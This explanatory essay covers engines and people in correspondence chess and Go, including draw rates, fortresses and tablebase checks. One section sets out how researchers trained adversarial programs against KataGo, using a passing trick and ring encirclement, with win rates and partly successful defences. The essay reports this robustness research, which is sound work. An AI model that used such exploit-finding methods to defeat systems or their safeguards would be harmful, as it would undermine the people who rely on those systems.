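The engine was no help in getting there, because it gave more than a dozen moves the same score, about 0.30 in White's favour. The game file in *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American* (jacksontomas) includes engine scores for the first 71 moves, and during the long manoeuvre they stay between −0.24 and +0.41. Scores in this range mean that the engine predicts a draw and rates the sensible moves almost equally. The override calculation for freestyle teams hardly applies here, because a person who chooses among a dozen equally rated moves on other grounds loses nothing by the engine's estimate.

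Edwards spent 38 moves repositioning his knight, bishop and queen until Osipov had to push the pawn one square. He kept count on a whiteboard because of the fifty-move rule, under which a game is drawn if each side makes 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. In his essay, he writes that he could have forced the pawn forward again, but that it would have taken more than 50 moves. Instead, he opened the position by exchanging pawns, and Osipov held the draw. In his notes to the game, he calls the exchange a tempting opportunity, so the fifty-move rule may only partly explain his choice.

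The game shows that a person can make and carry out a long plan where an engine offers no guidance, but not that the plan was better than the engine's apparently aimless moves. The engine rated the position as nearly level, and the game was drawn. Edwards is sure he missed a win, but he was still looking for it when he spoke to Carter. The difference in how the two players worked also counts against him. Edwards averaged five days a move, spent thousands of hours on the game and towards the end devoted one of his two servers to it, while Osipov played almost all his moves within a day. Edwards calls the defence amazing and credits it to Osipov himself, but Osipov replied so quickly that his engine may have done most of the analysis.

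### Essential or pointless?

Edwards calls it a fantasy that someone could draw with a correspondence grandmaster by running Stockfish on a laptop, and he challenges people who say they could to prove it. He attributes the draws to the "mammoth investment in human time" made by grandmasters who have learned how to question their engines.

Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth among American correspondence players, took a similar position when Nastasio interviewed him for *Talking modern correspondence chess* (2018). He was still using a computer he had bought in 2008, which suggests that hardware was not decisive at that time. He would list the possible pawn moves in a notepad, then the knight moves, then the bishop moves, and have the engine analyse candidates that neither he nor the engine had examined. He thought that someone who merely copied the engine could reach a fairly decent rating but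 not the top. Long time limits might favour people because, in Relyea's view, an engine plays little better after ten hours than after ten minutes, while a person can play much better.

Readers of the interview with Morrow disagreed. One wrote that chess ability was largely irrelevant to this kind of play, citing Anson Williams, one of its best players, who was rated only about 1600 in ordinary chess. Another thought Morrow's real skill was data science. Edwards would partly agree. His advice for becoming a correspondence grandmaster includes a computer science degree, enough money for servers and no job, but also playing through hundreds of games with similar pawn structures, which would be wasted effort if chess knowledge were useless. A reader of Nickel's 2025 article considers correspondence chess itself unnecessary, because engine tournaments already produce the same games without people.

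A human idea that seemed better than the engine's may also prove wrong when a newer engine checks it. jacksontomas points to old games whose annotators spent dozens of hours proving a win against the program Fritz 10, only for Stockfish 15 to refute the analysis quickly. When Edwards used neural-network engines to check his best correspondence games from earlier years, he found serious errors in nearly all of them.

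Morrow did not expect the human role to last. He predicted in 2018 that within 25 years, a careful player with a good database and the strongest engine would play practically perfect chess and never lose. By 2025, about 98% of games in many events were already draws.

### What a table full of draws can show

The draws do not show whether the humans still contribute anything. Chess is very probably a draw with good play, as Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, already believed in the 19th century. If so, nobody can do better than draw against an opponent who makes no losing mistake. A brilliant human partner then gets the same half point as a useless one whose engine also avoids losing mistakes, regardless of whether the human or the engine prevented them.

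Suppose each human-engine team loses 1% of its games. Then 2% of games have a winner, which matches Nickel's figure of 98% draws. The table gives three invented situations that would all produce this result.

| Games the engine would lose on its own | Effect of the human | Games the team loses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | prevents two losses in three | 1% | 98% |
| 1% | none | 1% | 98% |
| 0.5% | doubles the losses | 1% | 98% |

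To find out whether human-engine teams do better than unaided engines, someone would have to enter both in the same tournament, as in the early freestyle tournaments. The ICCF's results don't identify players who simply enter their engine's first choice, although someone could accept Edwards's challenge and do this openly. Learning anything would take a long time, because a finalist plays only 16 games in two years. Researchers would need about 2,300 games by unaided engines and as many by teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 1% and a 2% loss rate at the usual 5% significance level.

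The ceiling therefore doesn't show whether the human partner is useful. Other observations suggest that people now prevent few losses. Edwards says that in his eight games with Black in the final, he aimed for the quickest and cleanest route to a draw, and in three that he annotates, he let the computer find it. At least two of the four decisive games among those who kept playing resulted from slips that an engine connected directly to the server would not have made. People may still occasionally contribute an idea like the one Edwards had against Lobanov, but such ideas probably decide few games between today's teams.

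### Where people still lose

Wins are more common in lower-rated events. ICCF's *S-Open/10-pr 10, 10th Webchess Open Tournament prel 10* shows a seven-player preliminary group in August 2025, with 12 of its 21 games finished. Four players rated from 2074 to 2428 had drawn all six games among themselves. The other six finished games were wins against the two lowest-rated players, at 1800 and 1612. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2428 should score about 0.88 a game against one rated 2074, so a draw between them would be a mild upset in ordinary chess. Their draw is only one game, but it is what one would expect if both players had similar engines.

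Results vary a good deal between groups. ICCF lists 78 finished games for a section of 13 players rated around 2260. At least five of them drew all 12 of their games, and those at the bottom lost only one or two. But in ICCF's *MT-Kolesnik/SF3 Board 2, Rudolf Kolesnikov Team Tournament SF3 Board 2*, a team semi-final, one player lost seven of 12 games and drew the other five.

These losses show that the human partner can still make a large difference, mostly by making the team weaker than it needs to be. Someone who reliably entered the moves of a free engine would be unlikely to lose seven games in 12. The results don't show whether the player used no engine, trusted an old one, overruled a good one or entered moves carelessly. An opponent could win such a game just by entering an engine's moves, so wins in the lower sections are poor evidence that people improve on their engines.

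### Attempts to bring back decisive games

Organisers have begun to experiment with the rules. The most ambitious trial began on 15 November 2025 with 13 players, ten of them correspondence grandmasters, and 78 games. It tests a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist who also gave the $2,000 in prize money. A win earns five points and a loss none. A draw splits four points 3–1 in favour of the player with more material at the end, or 2–2 if material is level or the game ends before move 31. For example, a player who draws an ending with a rook against a knight would get three points and the opponent one. The trial uses these points as a tie-break.

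Readers of Nickel's announcement objected that the side with less material often has the better position, and that players would avoid sacrifices for fear of ending a draw a pawn down. Rutar expects livelier play, because White moves first and would be disappointed by a level draw. Nickel wrote that the first results would take months.

The new scoring system could give people something to do again, at least for a while. An engine that scores two moves at 0.00 does not distinguish a draw worth three points from a draw worth one, so the player would have to judge which drawn position leaves an extra pawn on the board. A programmer could remove the human player's advantage by programming an engine to use the new scoring.

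A second approach is to make players start from unbalanced positions, as engine tournaments do. In the forum thread started by Jouni (2025), in *ICCF tries to value draws*, a participant in one such ICCF event looks forward to a tournament in which 99% of the games will not be draws. This is his expectation, not a result, and if it came true it would not help much to find the better player. Suppose that two equally strong players play the same opening twice, once on each side, and that the favoured side wins with probability w and otherwise draws. One of them comes out ahead only if exactly one of the two games has a winner, which happens with probability

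2w(1 − w).

At w = 0.5 this is 50%. At w = 0.99 it is 2%, because each player nearly always wins with the better side and the pair of games ends 1–1. The best openings are those an engine can only just hold, and organisers would have to replace them as engines improved.

ICCF (2025) describes a tie-break that rewards predicting the opponent's moves. During a set stretch of the game, players must submit each ordinary move with at least one conditional move, which consists of a reply they expect and their answer to it. They get a point each time the opponent accepts the sequence, and whoever has more points wins the tie-break for that game. This tests how well players know their opponent's habits or engine.

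Shuffled starting positions have not eliminated ties either. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) describes a seven-player final that ran from August 2022 to June 2026. The organisers had to add an extra tie-break, which favoured the player with the lower Chess 960 rating.

The world championship still attracts players despite the draws. In 2026, 221 people entered its preliminaries, 22.78% more than in 2025, according to Tani. Interest in other ICCF events is weaker. Tournaments in which players can qualify for titles attracted exactly 1,000 entrants in 2025, down 7.92% from 1,086, and 406 in the first half of 2026. The next championship final, the 35th, is due to start in 2027, and Tani hopes 17 qualified players will want to take part.

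## When are engines wrong, and who finds out?

Jon Edwards won one of his correspondence games by recognising a fortress that engines of the time had misjudged. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the side with more material cannot break. An engine can make such errors and still be rated hundreds of points above any human, because its rating depends only on its results against the opponents it meets, and the positions it misjudges may rarely occur in those games.

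### How a fortress misleads an engine

Engines search ahead and score the positions they reach, and a fortress can cause errors in both steps. Suppose White is a rook ahead but cannot break through. White can move pieces back and forth in thousands of ways and still be a rook ahead at the end of every line, so minimax gives the current position a large advantage too. The search would find the draw if it reached the fifty-move rule, but that can be 100 half-moves ahead, and White can restart the count by pushing a pawn or sacrificing material, which adds more lines to examine.

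A neural network could in principle recognise a fortress without searching, but it learns from games in which an extra rook nearly always wins. A person can instead check whether any file is open and whether the defender covers every square where an attacking piece could get in. If there is no way in, the person doesn't have to calculate the attacker's moves.

### The queen sacrifice of April 2025

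On 8 April 2025 Stockfish played White against Leela in an online engine tournament, with 30 minutes a side and 5 seconds added per move. After White's 47th move, Stockfish had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and was attacking the black king. Leela then took a knight with its queen, and Stockfish recaptured with a pawn. By the usual piece values, White was now seven points ahead.

The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) says that Stockfish had evaluated the position as essentially a certain win, but White's queen and rooks had no way in. Once Leela's bishop stood in front of the white f-pawn, none of White's six pawns could move or capture. Protected black pawns closed the two files that had no white pawn on them. Stockfish moved its pieces around for more than 30 moves, then gave up a rook for a pawn, which was the only way to open a line. That left it with a queen against a bishop and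 a knight, which covered every square where the queen could enter. The game was drawn after 132 moves.

Uski posted the game on a computer-chess forum under the title *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0*, and other members ran engines on it. After about five minutes on 30 processor threads, Stockfish 17.1 scored the queen sacrifice at +3.12 for White, on a scale where +1.00 means winning half the games. When a user played the game forward to move 81, Stockfish still gave +1.03. Leela, on an old computer, immediately gave +0.85, which is closer to the truth but still too high for a drawn position. Crystal, a modified version of Stockfish, came down to +0.11 in 27 minutes.

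Stockfish nevertheless ranked the sacrifice as Black's best move, because it scored the next-best move even better for White, at +5.27. A player who followed its first choice would have chosen correctly, but a spectator who accepted its evaluation would have expected White to win.

The Spectator column that said humans can "readily perceive" the fortress appeared more than a month after the game had ended in a draw. People get fortresses wrong too. In the column's other example, from 1970, Laszlo Hazai gave up his queen for a knight to build one. His opponent, Arshak Petrosian, took the queen at once and could not win, although analysis shows that delaying the capture would have won. On the forum, one member moved White's king closer to the pawns to see whether the defence still worked. The new position also looked like a fortress to him until Crystal found what seemed to be progress for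 White.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes another case, from an engine tournament in which Leela built a fortress in a lost position. Stockfish scored the position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. The paper reports that a large network of Leela's type, without any search, gave a 76% probability of a draw and put 93% on the only move that held it. The people who trained the network chose this example, so it shows that such a network can judge a position better than Stockfish, but not how often it does.

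Sometimes Stockfish is right and Leela is wrong. In the final of another engine championship, which Stockfish won by 35 games to 18 with 47 draws, Leela seemed to have a fortress in game 84. Stockfish manoeuvred for a long time, forced the defending bishop off its diagonal on move 74, and won. In game 94, Stockfish's search had reached a win with eight pieces left on the board while Leela's evaluation was still near zero. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) calls such large differences "quite rare" in recent finals. Spectators can't settle them by always believing the same engine.

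### Checking engines against proof

In positions with up to seven pieces, tablebases can show whether an engine's move is correct. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) used them to check both engines on about 18 million positions with three to five pieces. It counted a mistake whenever an engine's move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of the won positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela.

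Some of the mistakes were surprisingly simple. With queen and rook against a lone pawn, Stockfish spoiled only 0.26% of the wins, but in 87% of these mistakes the pawn was under attack. Sadmine and colleagues note that people usually don't miss capturing it.

These percentages don't apply to the engines people use for analysis, because the test switched off the search and limited Stockfish to a rating of 2850. Searching only 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' errors. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier test on one difficult five-piece ending, a small search eliminated all of Leela's errors in the easier positions. Other errors remained, and in one position Leela needed 12,000 simulations to switch to a correct move.

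Such errors hardly affect results. Uski, in *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, reports a match of 38,184 games between Stockfish with tablebases and Stockfish without them. The version without them won 9,725 games and lost 9,920, for a score of 49.74%. A contributor to *8man Endgame Tablebases ELO gain?* explains that an engine can misjudge a position and still play the right move, as long as it scores that move above the others. An engine's results therefore reveal little about errors in its evaluations.

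The known failures are becoming rarer, though nobody seems to have measured how fast. *Understanding Chess Engines' Evaluations*, a Lichess update of a 2015 article, replaced many of the original examples because newer engines got them right. It still reports a fortress that Stockfish 14 scored at −5.45, and a completely closed position, which it describes as drawn, at −11.50. In June 2026, a forum user quoted in *Which engine is best in winning drawn tablebases endgames?* (syzygy, 2026) suspected that Stockfish often scores drawn tablebase endings at 0.00 even without consulting a tablebase. Someone could measure the trend by running each year's engines on one fixed set of positions, perhaps starting with the collection in *Diversifying AI* (2023) of fortresses and puzzles that are difficult for engines.

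Go has no tablebases, but mathematicians have solved some specially constructed endgames. In these, stones that can no longer die divide the board into separate areas, so a program can work out the value of each area and combine the results. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) gave KataGo 22 such problems, each of which White wins by half a point with perfect play. When it searched 100 positions per move, KataGo chose a winning move about 74% of the time.

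More search did not reliably help. In one problem, KataGo never found the only winning move, even after searching more than 200,000 positions, and it put White's chances below 40% when they were 100%. In another, it chose a winning move after a short search but a losing one after a longer one. When Husna and Müller had it play out mostly easier endgames against the exact solver, it kept the win in 90.8% of them. The problems are unusually hard, and an error may lose only a single point, so such mistakes would not change the winner in most games.

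### Lee Sedol's wedge

AlphaGo made a much larger mistake in public. In March 2016 Lee Sedol played White in the fourth game of their match, which he had already lost three games to none. On move 78 he wedged a stone between two black stones in the centre. AlphaGo's network had given that move a probability of about one in 10,000, so the search had hardly considered it. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo went wrong on move 79, when it still put its chance of winning at about 70%, and that this estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

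Later analysis suggests that the wedge would have failed against the best reply. If so, it worked in practice without being objectively correct, like the surprises that chess players prepare. It still exposed a fault in AlphaGo, which answered badly and took eight moves to detect the damage.

Chess engines of this type can overlook moves in a similar way. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a hard puzzle in which Leela's network gave the winning knight check a probability of only 7.4%. Leela found the forced checkmate only after someone entered that first move.

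### A program trained to beat KataGo

Lee had to find AlphaGo's mistake during a game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for such mistakes systematically. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than itself, and learned only from its own moves. It used KataGo's network to predict the replies when it searched ahead. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones with more search.

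The first weakness the program found was almost a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The program left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo, playing without search, passed before capturing them. Under the rules KataGo used, the territory then did not count, and KataGo lost 99.9% of these games. Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo that prevented premature passing and restarted the training.

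The second weakness lay in KataGo's judgement of which stones were safe. The program got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, and then surrounded the ring itself. A human player would see the danger and save the ring. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often reversed this only one move before it lost the ring. By then the game was beyond saving. These are the results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the rule against passing:

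| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Won by the attacking program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. At 10 million, each move takes more than an hour on an expensive home computer. More search helped, but not enough to make KataGo safe in practice. The figures in the last two rows are less certain than the others. The bottom row is based on only 50 games, so its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

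The attacking program beats KataGo but plays Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Elo ratings cannot represent these circular results. If KataGo were rated 1,000 points above the program, the Elo formula would give the program an expected score of 0.3% against KataGo, but its actual score was 97%.

People could also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and the team's Go expert, studied the program's games and carried out the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, although the world's best player needs about two from KataGo for an even game. Others used the method to beat several other leading programs, including FineArt.

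### Did the defences hold?

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the training games from positions in which the attack was already under way, so that KataGo would learn to save the ring. By May 2023 the original attacking program could no longer win a game in 50 against a new network that searched only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacking program further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. It still used a ring, but in a slightly different way.

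In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. For the first, they had KataGo and an attacking program take turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's, to see whether the weakness came from KataGo's network design. That design may have led KataGo to learn a local rule for judging the safety of a group, which fails on large rings. The researchers then trained new attacks against each program.

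| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Different ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Final attacker from the training | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
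| Vision transformer | Different ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack in the second row, which did not use a ring, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. A rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing, which brought one of the attacker's dead groups back to life.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games when the defended program searched 4,096 positions a move. Each defence also worked well against the attacks the program had practised against, but not against slightly different rings, which a person finds no harder to deal with. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them, which limited how many attacks the program could practise against.

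The vision transformer results show that KataGo's type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely explanation, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. They have not tested this directly, and they suggest training against more varied opponents as one possible remedy.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the win rate of more than 97%, but that figure comes from tests on a 2022 network and does not show how vulnerable KataGo is in 2026. Finding out would require training and testing a new attack on a current network, since KataGo has trained against the old ones.

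### Who finds which errors

Lee found AlphaGo's error using only his own judgement. A person can also explain why a fortress holds, while an engine's evaluation includes no explanation. But people notice errors mainly in positions they reach, and they can be wrong, as Petrosian was in 1970.

A second engine exposes an error only if it does not make the same one. Stockfish and Leela use different searches and different networks, so when their evaluations differ widely, a person knows which positions to check. Comparing KataGo with FineArt or Leela Zero would probably not have revealed the problem with rings, because the attack works on all of them.

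The attacking program found a fault that nobody was known to have exploited, but it needed a copy of KataGo to practise against and about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training had used. People also contributed. Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, inspired the project by constructing a board position that caused KataGo trouble, and Pelrine later analysed how the attack worked.

Proof is the only one of these methods that always shows which side is right, and in Go it can detect errors of a single point. It can also correct people, as in ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* (2022), which used tablebases with one more piece than usual to check composed puzzles and famous endgame analyses. Proof is limited to positions that someone can solve, but mathematicians can construct suitable ones. *Impartial Games* (2022) constructed a chess position that follows the theory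 of Nim, a game in which players remove counters from heaps. In that position, Leela's network gave a losing move a probability of 50.4%, although a short search corrected the error.

Researchers can sometimes find errors without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compared Leela's evaluations of equivalent positions, such as a board and its mirror image. If the two scores differ, at least one must be wrong.

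### Why professionals had not noticed

KataGo came out in 2019, and professionals and amateurs studied with it for about three years before Wang and colleagues published their attack. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. The most likely reason is that normal games almost never reach the necessary positions. One player has to make moves that would lose to an amateur, and the other has to let a huge group be surrounded. Professionals do neither, and the lines KataGo recommends to them do not lead to these positions.

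Deference may also have made the fault harder to find. A player who feels uneasy about a group when KataGo shows a 99% chance of winning has good reason to assume that KataGo is right. Someone looking for errors would have to investigate exactly the positions where its evaluations are most confident.

Even a very large number of ordinary games would not have helped much. If an error occurs in a share p of games, the chance of seeing none in n independent games is

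(1 − p)^n.

If players had checked a million games without finding the error, they could be 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than about three games per million, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is 5%. But this holds only for games like the ones they checked, and an opponent who aims for the ring can produce the error in nearly every game.

It was therefore reasonable for professionals to trust KataGo when preparing to play each other. They needed good advice about the positions that professionals reach, and years of ordinary games are a fair test of that advice. But those games don't reliably test how KataGo handles positions that someone has chosen because it misjudges them.

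## How did Go professionals adopt the machines' moves?

Go professionals now build their openings around KataGo's advice, but in early 2016 most did not expect a machine to beat their best players. In February 2016, Kim, An and Chu wrote in *AlphaGo의 인공지능* that people had expected Go to stay out of computers' reach for some time, even after computers had beaten champions at chess and quiz games. They suspected this might soon change, because AlphaGo had just beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

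Fan's defeat left doubt about whether AlphaGo could beat a top player, since he was only a second-dan professional and the highest rank is ninth dan. Lee Sedol was a ninth dan, and Wikipedia credits him with the second-highest number of international titles at the time. In his *8 years later*, Lee recalls expecting a casual experiment and an easy victory. Most people expected him to win, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’* (2026). But Fan's games dated from October 2015, and DeepMind had spent the following five months improving AlphaGo, so those games showed only how well an older version played.

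AlphaGo won the match, held in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, by four games to one. Some professionals still thought it had only beaten one man. According to headlines listed by Asia Pacific Memo, on the day of the second game China's Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, put his own chances against AlphaGo at 60 to 70%, and Japan's Iyama Yuta called its progress frightening. A year later, Ke lost 3–0 to a newer version.

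### Move 37

One move in the second game did more than any other to change professionals' opinion of AlphaGo. AlphaGo, playing Black, placed its 19th stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth line. Players had learned to use the third line to claim territory along the edge and the fourth to build influence towards the centre. Pressing down from the fifth line seemed wasteful because it let White take a wide strip of territory underneath.

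*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that AlphaGo's engineers found the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move. That estimate measured how unusual the move was, not how good it was. AlphaGo chose the move because its search favoured the resulting positions. In game 4, AlphaGo was unprepared for one of Lee's moves because it had given that move a similarly low probability.

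One commentator double-checked his screens for a mistake before calling AlphaGo's play "an original move", according to Google Arts & Culture. Kill Screen's *Just what are we losing to Google's AlphaGo* quotes another reaction: "I don't really know if it's a good or bad move." Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. After losing, he said he was speechless and had never felt ahead. He had believed that AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

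A member of the AlphaGo team wrote on Google Arts & Culture that a creative move has to work as well as be original, since anyone can play an original move by placing a stone at random. The writer counts move 37 as creative because it proved critical to the win. The result alone is weak evidence of that, since the players made more than 150 further moves and AlphaGo might have won without it. But the game showed professionals that a move almost all of them would have rejected could belong to a winning plan, which gave them good reason to reconsider other moves they had learned to reject.

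### The invasion that teachers warned against

One of those moves was the early invasion at the 3-3 point, which is on the third line from each of the two nearest edges. Players often start a game by placing a stone on the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from both edges. This stone helps its owner build towards the sides and the centre but leaves the corner open, so the opponent can invade at 3-3, diagonally between the stone and the corner.

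The defender then blocks on one side, and the invader extends along the edge in the other direction. After a few more moves, the invader has a small group in the corner that the defender can no longer capture, and the defender has a wall of stones around it, facing outwards.

Teachers told pupils not to invade a corner early in the game. The invader gains only a few points, while the opponent gets a wall whose value depends on what lies in front of it. On a nearly empty board, the wall can help its owner claim a whole side or attack any stone that comes near. Teachers recommended waiting until there were enough stones nearby that the wall would be of little use.

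An updated AlphaGo invaded corners early in online games against professionals around New Year 2017, and it changed the moves that followed. In the traditional sequence, the invader finished with extra moves along the second line, which enlarged the corner but let the defender repair weak points in their wall. AlphaGo left those moves out. Its corner was safe without them, so it could play elsewhere while the wall still had gaps. The defender then had to use a move to repair the wall or risk an attack on it.

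Engines rate many of these early invasions as roughly even. This is consistent with the principle that a wall is worth more on an empty board, but it suggests that teachers had overvalued this particular wall, partly because they were judging the version without gaps. However, players have to rely on the engine's estimate of the wall's long-term value.

### From AlphaGo's games to engines at home

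At first, players could only study AlphaGo's published games. They could copy an invasion, but they could not see how AlphaGo would have played if the opponent had blocked on the other side. Segye Ilbo's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… 'AI 스승'에 대국 공부* (2026) reports that Go players disagreed sharply about adopting AI, but that the disagreement faded after DeepMind published its research.

The first Go program of this kind that the public could use was Leela, released in February 2017. Its successor, Leela Zero, also gave its name to the chess engine Leela. TuesdayBornWhale (2025) notes in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that players also got interfaces for exploring the engine's choices. They could test a recommendation, much as chess players do when preparing an opening, by entering the move a teacher would have preferred and seeing how far the winning chance fell.

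For the 3-3 invasion, a player could add the traditional second-line moves and compare the evaluation with and without them. A reader commenting on Karlsson's blog argues that seeing such alternative sequences and refutations can help people learn, even though the engine gives no reasons in words. Public engines let players investigate AlphaGo's ideas in positions they had never seen AlphaGo play. They also let a professional check a whole repertoire of corner sequences in private, without waiting for opponents to test it.

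### What changed in nearly 70,000 games

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements of how professionals adopted the machines' moves. It covers 69,996 professional games played from 2003 to 2021, with about 15 million moves by 1,714 players. The researchers extracted the joseki from these games, which are established corner sequences that players consider fair to both sides.

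The study defines a standard pattern as the first eight stones in a quarter of the board, with the players alternating. It focuses on the corner where the first fight takes place, because stones already on the board affect later fights. It excludes sequences in which a player adds two stones in a row to the corner because the opponent has played elsewhere. These exclusions left 52,507 games, three quarters of the total. Choi and colleagues also repeated the analysis with ten moves instead of eight.

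They compared the years before and after Leela's release in February 2017:

| Measure | Before public engines | Peak afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pattern that later became the favourite | almost 0% | 18.7% |
| Combined share of the four most common patterns | 8–13% | 37% |
| Concentration index | about 0.005 | about 0.05 |

The concentration index, which economists call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, squares each pattern's share and adds up the results:

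H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

H is the chance that two randomly chosen patterns are the same. If players used ten patterns equally often, H would be 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If they all used a single pattern, it would be 1. Among professionals, H rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, as if they had gone from using 200 patterns equally often to using 20.

Much of that tenfold rise comes from the new favourite pattern, whose 18.7% share contributes 0.187², or 0.035, to the index. If the pattern and the index peaked in the same year, all the other patterns together contributed only about 0.015. That is still three times the earlier total, so players converged on more than one pattern. Even at the peak, 63% of the patterns played were outside the top four.

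The five most common patterns from before 2017 soon became rare, and four of the five most common patterns afterwards had hardly appeared before. Players used less clock time during the standard patterns and more in the later stages, where the play is too varied to prepare at home.

Choi and colleagues say that the new patterns are superior because they keep the two sides' winning chances closer to equal. Engines estimated those chances and also recommended many of the patterns, so favorable estimates are unsurprising. The estimates are still better than any human's, but they aren't an independent test of the claim.

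### No comparison group

The study has no control group. Every professional could use the new programs from about the same time, so the study compares players with their predecessors, not with similar players who had no engine. Some other change in 2017 could in principle have caused the shift. Choi and colleagues reply that the concentration of patterns had been low and steady for about 15 years, despite other software and the rise of new star players. Without strong engines, it is hard to explain why play suddenly concentrated on the moves they prefer just after they arrived.

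It is less clear how much of the change came from public engines. Professionals could copy the early 3-3 invasion from AlphaGo's games or from each other without running any program. AlphaGo's online games and Leela's release came within about two months of each other, so yearly figures can't separate their effects. The early Leela was also much weaker than AlphaGo, though people could later use stronger engines such as Leela Zero and KataGo.

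The study's published shares cover only corners in which the players kept alternating moves, and this may also affect the result. Engines often leave a corner early to play elsewhere, as AlphaGo did after its invasions. If professionals copied that habit too, more of their corners may have dropped out of the data because one player played there twice in succession.

### Why did the strongest players converge most?

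Choi and colleagues also compared the top and bottom tenths of professionals by annual ranking. Before 2017, the two groups' play was about equally concentrated in a few patterns. It then became more concentrated in both groups, especially the top one. The ten leading patterns of 2021 made up 66.8% of the top group's patterns and 52.6% of the bottom group's, up from 4.0% and 2.5% in 2003.

Choi and colleagues suggest that stronger players could make better use of engines. An engine recommends a sequence without explaining it, and a player who copies it still has to know how to respond when the opponent plays something else. The best players also had nobody stronger to learn from before the engines.

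Choi and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the data would look the same if top players had more reason to prepare. Their opponents study engines too, and a small loss in the corner matters more against someone who knows how to exploit it. Top players may also be younger, with fewer old habits to give up. The study shows who used the new patterns most, but using a pattern takes less understanding than the explanation implies.

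### Training with the blue spot

By 2026, professionals normally studied with an engine. KataGo's interface marks its recommended move with a blue spot. *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*, an MIT Technology Review article from 27 February 2026, reports that players now "train to replicate AI's moves as closely as they can", even when they do not understand the moves.

Shin Jin-seo is the best-known example. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* describes him opening KataGo each morning, following the moves it marks in blue and rearranging stones to work out the reasons for them. Shin calls this "almost like an ascetic practice". He says that KataGo became much stronger around 2020, around when he became the world's top player, and that it played a massive role in his rise. Other professionals were studying with KataGo too, so access to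 it can't explain why Shin became the best of them. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo* quotes the South Korean national coach, Mok Jin-seok, as saying that Shin absorbs KataGo's moves better than other professionals do.

According to Live in the Future, a 2022 study found that Shin's moves matched the engine's first choice 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. The games collected by Choi and colleagues average about 215 moves, or 107 for each player. At that length, Shin would match the engine on about 40 moves, and an average professional would match it on about 31.

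Those figures don't show that Go players follow their engines less closely than chess players do. The best chess players choose Stockfish's first move about 61% of the time, but Go offers many more legal moves, and several are often almost equally good, so a Go player can miss the engine's first choice and lose almost nothing.

The 2022 figures also cast doubt on the same article's claim that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to the engine's suggestions. If that were typical, each player would make 25 matching moves in the opening. An average professional, who matches KataGo on 28.5% of moves overall, would then match it on only about six later moves, or about 7% of them. That is hard to believe, because many later moves are obvious captures or forced replies. Unless agreement has risen much since 2022, openings that match this closely must be uncommon.

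Engines have also changed whom players study with. An official of the Korea Baduk Association, which oversees professional Go in South Korea, told Segye Ilbo that the best training used to be playing a professional and then reviewing the game with them. Group study has since declined, and Sosohoe, a long-established study group for professionals, has lost its reason to exist. A commenter on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* describes a similar loss at a school, where reviewing games with an engine replaced conversations that the engine could not provide.

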